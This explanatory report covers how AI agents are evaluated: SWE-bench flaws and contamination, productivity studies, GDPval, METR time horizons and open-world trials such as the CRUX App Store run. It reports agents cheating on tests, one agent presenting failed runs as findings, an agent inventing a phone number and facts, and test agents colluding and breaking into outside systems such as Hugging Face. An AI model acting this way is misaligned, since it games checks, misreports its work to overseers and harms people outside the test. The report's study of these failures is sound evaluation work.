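
On average, the agents passed the automatic tests on about 56 per cent of the bugs. Their adjusted score from the maintainers was 24 points lower, so roughly half of the passing patches were not good enough to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others for faults the hidden tests had missed, such as breaking different parts of the code or not properly fixing the bug.

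The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after criticism. METR thought better instructions might fix many of the problems. The comparison also favoured the agents, because maintainers ignored the usual requirement to supply new tests with a patch. Maintainers couldn't run the projects' normal automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the old human patches. These limits make the size of the gap uncertain, but 24 points is too large to attribute to fussy reviewers, and the adjustment already accounts for their inconsistency.

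The audit is weaker evidence about progress. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but most of that difference disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available at release. Newer models may also write tidier code. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure.

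### Broken tests and remembered answers

An agent can also write a good patch and still fail a SWE-bench problem. OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent).

The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a problem from the Pylint project, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. An agent that fixed the bug using a function with any other name would fail. In another problem, from the mathematics program SymPy, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The agent received a description of only one but had to pass tests for all three.

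OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for o3, so the figure of 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16 per cent of the 500, so an agent with no inside knowledge could hardly score much above 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. A further gain of two points might have come from better programming or from better guesses at function names.

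An agent might also score well because its model saw the answers during training. The projects' code and later fixes are on the public internet, where developers collect training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While it was working on one, its output included the detail that Django had added an "edit_only" option around version 4.1. The hidden tests required that option, but the problem description didn't specify it.

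To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, in up to 15 rounds. When asked about a Django problem by its ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the bug report and the exact fix. All three models could do something similar for some problems. This proves that they had seen parts of the test before, but not how many points they gained from it.

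In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the switch because Anthropic's models had led the older benchmark for most of its history, but it published examples that others could check. It later scrutinized SWE-Bench Pro in the same way.

The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each one and judged 249 broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

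If that estimate is right, only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, so a model that scored 80.3 must have passed many broken ones. Some tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered what an unreasonable test required. Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it, so adding a fixed number of points cannot correct for them.

### Do programmers get more done?

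Whether a patch is good enough to merge is still some way from whether the agent saves anybody time. Suppose a programmer would need T minutes to fix a bug alone, and c minutes to brief an agent and check its patch. If she accepts the patch with probability p and otherwise does the job herself, her expected time is

c + (1 − p)T.

An agent saves a developer time only if p, its chance of producing a good patch, is greater than c / T, where c is the time she spends briefing it and checking its work and T is the time she would take to fix the bug herself. If the bug would take her two hours and briefing and checking take half an hour, she breaks even when one patch in four is good. If she knows the code well enough to fix the bug in 40 minutes, she needs three good patches in four to break even. An agent with a given benchmark score can therefore save one developer time but slow another down.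 The formula also assumes that she spots every bad patch and learns nothing from the ones she rejects.

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had mostly known for years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The result surprised METR too, because the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help.

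The developers in that trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 39 per cent. METR began a second trial later in 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. In February 2026 METR said it distrusted these figures, because many developers now refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, if they might have to work without AI. The missing tasks were probably ones where AI helps most, so the real benefit may have been larger.

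Larger studies have since measured output instead of timing individual tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that colleagues later reversed didn't rise. This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't simply rubbish. But developers under orders to double their output can split one change into two, and code can stay in place without being useful.

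According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match. Somebody still has to review the code, test it with the rest of the program and decide what customers want, and an agent that speeds up coding leaves more of that work to do.

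The two studies show why a large rise in a coding score may produce a much smaller rise in finished software. This doesn't contradict the benchmarks, which were never meant to count releases. Neither study can show how well the scores predict output, because that would require comparing teams that used agents with different scores.

### Tests built from paid work

Other benchmark builders start with the work people are paid to do. OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025, with tasks from 44 occupations such as lawyer, nurse and engineer. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Other professionals compared the model's document, spreadsheet or slides with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. At first, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83 per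 cent for GPT-5.4.

Mazeika and colleagues released the Remote Labor Index in the same year, with 240 completed paid freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Reviewers found work below a professional standard in 45.6 per cent of failures, and incomplete or malformed files in 35.7 per cent.

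In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or beat the expert in roughly 40 per cent of GDPval comparisons but completed only 1.7 per cent of the freelance projects. GPT-5 is now several generations old, so the low figure is weak evidence about today's agents, but the contrast between the tests is still instructive. GDPval tasks come with a clear brief and the necessary files, and they call for documents of a kind that language models produce well. Many of the freelance projects require long work with specialised design software, and one missing file can make a project fail. A company that knew only that a test used "real paid work" could not have predicted whether GPT-5 would fail almost every task or come close to matching the experts.

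Expert comparisons are slow and expensive, so most people now quote GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which a language model does the grading. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* points out that this makes a test that relied on close human inspection much more like an ordinary automated benchmark. METR suspects that GDPval-AA scores have the same weakness as SWE-bench scores.

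Benchmark builders sometimes change a task to make it easier to mark. For *LiveAgentBench*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people had asked on websites such as Quora and Stack Overflow. Most were open-ended, so annotators rewrote them until each had one short, fixed answer that simple software could check. In an invented example, "Which of these three flats should I rent?" might become "Which of these three flats has the lowest rent per square metre?" The annotators tried to keep the skills that each question required, but the new question about flats no longer tests whether the agent can tell what matters to the tenant.

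### Which jobs do the benchmarks cover?

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to kinds of work and skills. Its matches agreed with those of two human annotators about 90 per cent of the time.

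Most of the tasks fell under computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6 per cent of US workers. Other fields also do most of their work on computers but hardly appear:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also concentrated on two skills, getting information and working with computers, and mostly left out dealing with other people. GDPval had the widest coverage, with tasks from 11 of the database's 23 job families, compared with three for SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues attributed the imbalance to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to describe and check.

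Scores on benchmarks that cover few kinds of work may still predict how well an agent does other work. An agent that is good at programming may also be good at legal research, because both require it to follow instructions and keep track of details. But nobody can confirm this for management if almost no benchmark contains management tasks. Even the count of job families overstates coverage, because a single task is enough for a family to be counted.

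In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) disagree that tests should mirror the economy. They argue that many jobs can't justify paying for the most advanced models, so anyone tracking those models should test them where they will have the most effect. Their benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible choice for an investor asking where AI will matter first, but it makes the benchmark nearly useless to a housing office deciding whether to buy an agent.

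### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. It has also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and had one attempt without human help.

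Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on which Epoch would judge an employee. They still counted this as failure, because every piece of work would have needed correction. Models did best at well-defined jobs such as coding and analysing data. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models, so a manager who trusted the report would have been worse off than one who had no report.

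New versions were tested in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch's index, but on the work tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the main finding.

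Some of the 17-point difference may be luck, because there were so few tasks and results varied between attempts. The order can also reverse when the tasks change, as it did on Kan and colleagues' benchmark, where GPT-6.2 Astra came first. The broad ranking held up better. In October, models with freely downloadable weights, which trail on benchmarks, also struggled with Epoch's well-defined tasks. So the index seems to separate strong models from much weaker ones, but an employer can't rely on it to choose between two leading models.

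A single overall score hides strengths in different fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points lower on the index's software version. A buyer who wanted a model for programming would have done better to ignore the overall score.

The finding that no model met the standard on any task also makes models look less capable than they are, because Epoch had removed a task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably at the first try. The task was making a basic chart, a step that staff now partly automate. If testers remove each task once a model masters it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. A fair measure of how much of Epoch's work AI can do would have to include the chart task.

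### Why scores come out too high or too low

| Cause | Usual effect | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Too high | New, private tasks that testers replace regularly |
| Training aimed at the test | Too high | Surprise tasks from fields nobody announced |
| Graders that miss quality | Too high | Blind review by people who would use the work |
| Cheating | Too high | Reading the agent's logs and failing runs that cheat |
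| Broken tasks | Too low, sometimes too high | Checking that several experts can pass by different routes |
| Small budgets | Too low | Reporting scores at several levels of spending |
| Incidental obstacles | Too low | Reporting crashes separately from wrong answers |

AI companies can train a model for a test without leaked answers. For any task precise enough to mark automatically, a company can reward its model thousands of times for passing similar tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* notes that some software for running benchmarks is now also used for training. It gives the example of a model that always guesses on multiple-choice medical questions. Guessing raises the model's exam mark, but a doctor would much prefer "I don't know" to a guess.

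An agent cheats when it gets credit without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer file or writing a program that recognises the test. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates from 25 of its own scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

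Cheating rates on other benchmarks may be quite different, but differences between agents as large as these could change a ranking. Suppose two agents both score 65 per cent on a benchmark that doesn't check for cheating, and one cheats in 1 per cent of its runs and the other in 60 per cent. The first must have passed honestly in at least 64 per cent of its runs, while the second may have done so in as few as 5 per cent. Poor code quality can also change the order, because it too varies between agents. In METR's audit, GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than Anthropic's models with similar test scores.

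Low scores can be misleading too. Testers running hundreds of tasks can't spend a thousand dollars on each, but a company with one valuable problem might. Agents also fail because websites limit how often they can visit or require proof that they are human. In Li and colleagues' test, about 12 per cent of the tasks given to one agent, AWorld, never ran properly because the software was unstable. Testers should exclude such failures when measuring what the underlying model could do, but include them if an office wants to leave the agent alone overnight, when nobody will be there to restart it.

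Benchmark designers can fix most of the broken tasks, and OpenAI found that AI agents are now useful for finding them. Designers can also report results at several budgets and count crashes separately. Contamination is manageable if testers write new tasks privately, but they have to keep paying for more. Blind human review catches poor quality, but its cost pushes people back towards automatic marking, which is risky because Epoch found in November that models favoured their own output over better work by people.

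No single improvement to benchmarks will remove two causes of the gap between agents' scores and their usefulness at work. Companies will train agents for whatever test customers care about, so a good benchmark becomes less reliable as it becomes better known. And scoring tasks separately cannot measure what happens to the work afterwards, when reviewers are busy or customers wanted something else.

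### How to measure prediction

Researchers could directly measure how well agents' scores predict useful work. This is easier for office work than for housework because testers can copy office tasks. They might recruit forty employers of different kinds and sizes and draw tasks at random from a month's incoming work, including vague requests and ones that turn out to be unnecessary. The draw should be random because employers would probably choose well-defined tasks.

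Around thirty agents would attempt each task, along with an employee who normally does such work. The person who requested the task would review a random sample of the results, without knowing where they came from, and say whether she could use each one without changes. The testers would record any requests for help and the minutes people spent briefing, checking and repairing. Three months later, they would look again for missed faults.

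The study would use the agents' benchmark scores from before it began to predict their rate of usable work. As in the study proposed for ImageNet scores, the researchers would derive a formula using data from half of the employers and test it on the rest.

A strong correlation would not be enough. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so across several years even a chess score might appear to predict good bookkeeping. The benchmark should have to beat a prediction based only on each model's release date. One simple measure is

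1 − (average error using the score / average error using the release date).

If predictions based on release date miss the true rate of usable work by 12 percentage points on average, and predictions based on the benchmark score miss by 4, the result is 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67. A result near zero would mean that the benchmark predicts usable work little better than the release date does, so a buyer could ignore it. The researchers should also report the measure for models released within the same few months, since buyers have to choose between those.

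Usable pieces of work may still not lead to more finished products, and for many programmers they did not. To find out, employers would have to randomly assign whole teams to agents with higher or lower scores for at least six months, and count releases, satisfied customers or closed cases. This second trial would need far more people than the first, and the agents would be out of date before it ended. Its results could still show how much of a gain in benchmark scores carries over to the output of an ordinary organisation, which may change more slowly than the models do.

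## Measuring open-world autonomy: what it costs and what it shows

No fixed set of tasks can cover everything an agent may meet in the open world. Some researchers still use benchmarks but report the results on a scale that is easier to interpret. Others instead closely study an agent doing a single large job.

### A scale in human hours

The best-known scale is METR's time horizon, which rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

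1. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the agents.
2. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If two people need 2 hours and 8 hours, the result is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
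3. An agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through one half.

The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 8 hours and b is 1. The agent then has a 50 per cent chance on an 8-hour task, 80 per cent on a 2-hour task and 20 per cent on a 32-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore only 2 hours.

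An 8-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

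In early 2026 the longest measured horizon rose from about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. METR (2026) had already enlarged its set of tasks in January, but the newest models could do nearly all of them. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

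METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

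The trend in time horizons is more dependable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the times people took to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

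Equal multiples of time also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

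Cheating can distort the scale, as it does other benchmarks. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

### Are METR's tasks too tidy?

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and software can mark the results. Much real work has none of these features. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's original study rated its tasks for messiness, and that no model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. It argues that this should have been the headline result. The models in that study are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents, but the criticism of the tasks still applies.

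METR largely accepts this criticism. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, and reports that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It also says that its human times reflect how long a task takes a new employee or freelancer, who has to learn about the project from scratch, rather than somebody who already knows it. Its main defence is that its follow-up work found a similar exponential trend in other fields, although the horizons themselves were very different.

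This is a good defence of using the chart to follow progress, but not of using it to predict what an agent can do in a particular job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, when staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 per cent without help. That implies a 50 per cent horizon of a few hours at most, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. But the October figure had doubled from 23 per cent in March, which supports METR's view that agents are also improving at work outside its task collection.

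Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80 per cent reliability. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as that on Google's. Naam derived these estimates from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, not from direct measurements by METR. Familiarity with the work accounts for some of the gap, because a job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take a newcomer a day or more, but it seems unlikely to account for a factor of 33.

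The November update also included tasks that software can't score. Models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks require more judgement than fixing a bug, but METR still sets the task, and the agent doesn't have to deal with a customer or wait for an official to approve a form.

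### Five features of an open-world evaluation

Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and 17 colleagues set out the alternative in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (May 2026). They use five features to decide whether a test belongs in this class:

- **Openness.** The agent deals with live users, services or platforms instead of a sealed copy.
- **Complexity and duration.** The job would take a person days or weeks, and later steps depend on earlier ones.
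- **Number of tasks.** There are few enough tasks for people to study each one closely.
- **Human intervention.** People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- **Method of evaluation.** The testers rely mainly on reading the agent's logs, not on an average score.

No single feature determines whether a study counts as a test of open-world autonomy. Kapoor and colleagues include an experiment in which agents wrote a large program, even though the environment was sealed, because it was one long job that people studied closely. They exclude Anthropic's search for security flaws in the Firefox browser because, although it took place in a real setting, it aimed to fix the flaws rather than measure the agent.

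The researchers allow human help in a test of autonomy because they mainly want to find the upper limit of what agents can do. If a website blocks an agent for not being human, for example, the agent may still be able to do the rest of the task. But help makes it harder to tell how much of the result is the agent's own work, so Kapoor and colleagues want testers to record when, why and how people stepped in.

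### Getting an app into the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues started a series of such trials called CRUX. In the first, an agent had to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They asked for a simple app because they were more interested in the slow, bureaucratic work around programming, such as getting security certificates, preparing a privacy policy and filling in Apple's questionnaires, than in the programming itself.

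The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer for days at a time. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and GitHub. The researchers first did two dry runs that stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

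People intervened five times. Four interventions had causes outside the agent, such as a crash in OpenClaw and an Apple security dialog that blocks automated clicks. The fifth was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it. After a reminder, it found a stored access key and carried on.

The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes. Partway through, without prompting, the agent handed the checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, and its running costs fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the earlier rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

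According to the logs, the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the researchers for one. They had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make one up. Apple published the app, so a benchmark that checked only for publication would have counted the run as a success and missed the invented number.

Apple's approval is also weak evidence of quality. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the agent's picture for the store page had obvious formatting errors. The reviewers raised no serious objections, so the trial couldn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

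### A compiler and a shop

Other developers and researchers have run single long trials with different jobs. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The compiler passed 99 per cent of a demanding set of standard tests and could compile the Linux operating system. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC, an established compiler, even with GCC's speed improvements switched off. Once the agents' code reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else.

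Enthusiasts thought the agents had done months of expert work in days, while critics thought no competent engineer would be proud of the compiler. Kapoor and colleagues blame some of this disagreement on the lack of any statement of what the experiment was measuring. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can keep working productively towards a precise specification, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software fit for everyday use.

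Running a shop has no such specification. In June 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real businesses, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, where it managed stock, set prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost a lot of money in the first phase because the agent planned badly, invented facts and gave excessive discounts. In a second phase, with newer models, the shop made a weekly profit, but staff from the *Wall Street Journal* talked the agent into giving stock away. Andon Labs has since given another Claude agent a three-year lease on a street shop and told it to hire employees and make a profit.

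The shop is closer to open-world autonomy than the compiler, because customers can try things that nobody listed beforehand. Its results are also harder to interpret. The second phase changed other things besides the model, so the profit doesn't show how much newer models alone helped.

The amount of human guidance can determine whether an agent succeeds. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and colleagues asked two coding agents to train a neural network to act as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents produced solutions that passed the test but didn't do what the researchers wanted. One of them succeeded when a person guided it. A headline that said only "AI agent trains a computer" would have left out the guidance the agent needed.

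### What can one success prove?

The calculation for accident-free homes also works for an unbroken run of successes. If an agent has the same independent chance p of success on every run, the lowest p compatible with n successes out of n, at 95 per cent confidence, comes from setting pⁿ equal to 0.05:

p = 0.05^(1/n).

At a one-sided 95 per cent confidence level, one success in a single attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent, and ten successes in ten attempts with a rate as low as 74 per cent.

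| Successes without a failure | Lowest compatible success rate | Cost at $1,000 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $1,000 |
| 3 | 37% | $3,000 |
| 10 | 74% | $10,000 |
| 59 | 95% | $59,000 |
| 299 | 99% | $299,000 |

METR needs about 1,000 runs to measure one model's time horizon. Running the app trial that many times would cost about $1 million and would mean submitting 1,000 breathing apps to Apple.

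The verdict also depends on how the testers define success. If they count any published app, the agent succeeded in its only attempt, and its true success rate could be anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent. If they count only apps published without avoidable help, the agent failed that attempt, and its true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 95 per cent. The second definition is closer to autonomy, and by that standard the agent narrowly failed.

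Single runs are even worse for ranking systems. If agent A succeeds 80 per cent of the time and agent B 60 per cent, and each makes one attempt, there is a 32 per cent chance that only A succeeds, a 12 per cent chance that only B does, and a 56 per cent chance that they tie. A tester who wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, using the usual statistical standard, would need about 80 runs of each agent, which would cost around $160,000 at the price of the app trial.

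Selective publicity is another difficulty. If 20 teams each attempt a job at which agents succeed 5 per cent of the time, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one team will have a success to announce, and readers may never hear about the failures. Kapoor and colleagues note that the people who ran an experiment are often the only ones to report on it. They recommend publishing the logs so that others can check the conclusions, but a log can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and its readers may miss things.

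A single success can still be important. A business that wants to leave an agent in charge needs to know how often it fails, but a spammer can keep trying until it succeeds. At $25 an attempt, even a 5 per cent success rate would give a spammer a published app for about $500, ignoring the initial setup and the cost of waiting for Apple. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, so that the company could prepare for a flood of such apps. One run was enough evidence to justify that warning, but far too little to justify selling the agent as a reliable app developer.

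### Harm to people outside the test

Open-world trials involve people who never agreed to take part. Apple's reviewers spent time on the breathing app. The phone number the agent invented came from a range reserved for fiction, but another number might have belonged to a stranger. In AI Village, a project where several agents pursue real-world goals together, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

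A sealed test can also harm outsiders if the seal fails. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the testers would score them.

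Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

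These incidents are evidence of ability, since the agents got into systems that nobody had prepared for a test. They are also a reason for testers to be careful about what they tell an agent, because an agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation has less reason to avoid damaging it. In the App Store trial, the researchers truthfully told the agent that they were evaluating it and that it was dealing with Apple.

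Kapoor and colleagues also kept their agent on an isolated virtual machine, checked its progress daily and required a person to approve the app's release. Nobody noticed the invented phone number until later. They now recommend having a second AI system watch the agent and report anything suspicious immediately. Daily checks may be enough for a breathing app, but would be too slow for an agent that could break into another company's computers within an hour.

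### Choosing a test

| Test | Cost | Repeatability | Realism | Risk to outsiders | Claim that success supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy task | Usually low | Exact | Low | Very low | The system has the ability that the task isolates |
| Benchmark | High to build, low per task | High until answers leak | Varies with the tasks | Low if isolation holds | The system does better than others on tasks like these |
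| Simulation | High to build, low to run | High | Limited to what the designers included | Low if isolation holds | The system copes with the complications in the simulation |
| Open-world trial | From under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars a run, plus expert time | Low | High | Can be serious | The system can do this job at least once, with the help recorded |

The time horizon belongs with the benchmarks in this table, even though its unit is human hours. Like them, it has a low cost per task and gives comparable results, and it therefore has the same trouble with messy work. The tests Hong described, which were based on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, fall between a benchmark and an open-world trial. Trials of robots in strangers' homes are also open-world tests, but a mistake there can injure someone.

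Open-world trials could regain some of the comparability that made benchmarks useful if several groups gave their agents the same job, budget and rules about human help, and agreed in advance on what counts as success. The groups still couldn't repeat a trial exactly, because Apple may change its forms and a later agent may find an account of the first attempt online.

CRUX plans to change the job from one trial to the next. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also makes progress harder to measure, as with Cohen's changing challenges. Kapoor and colleagues listed AI research, AI governance, complex software and physical tasks as subjects for later trials.
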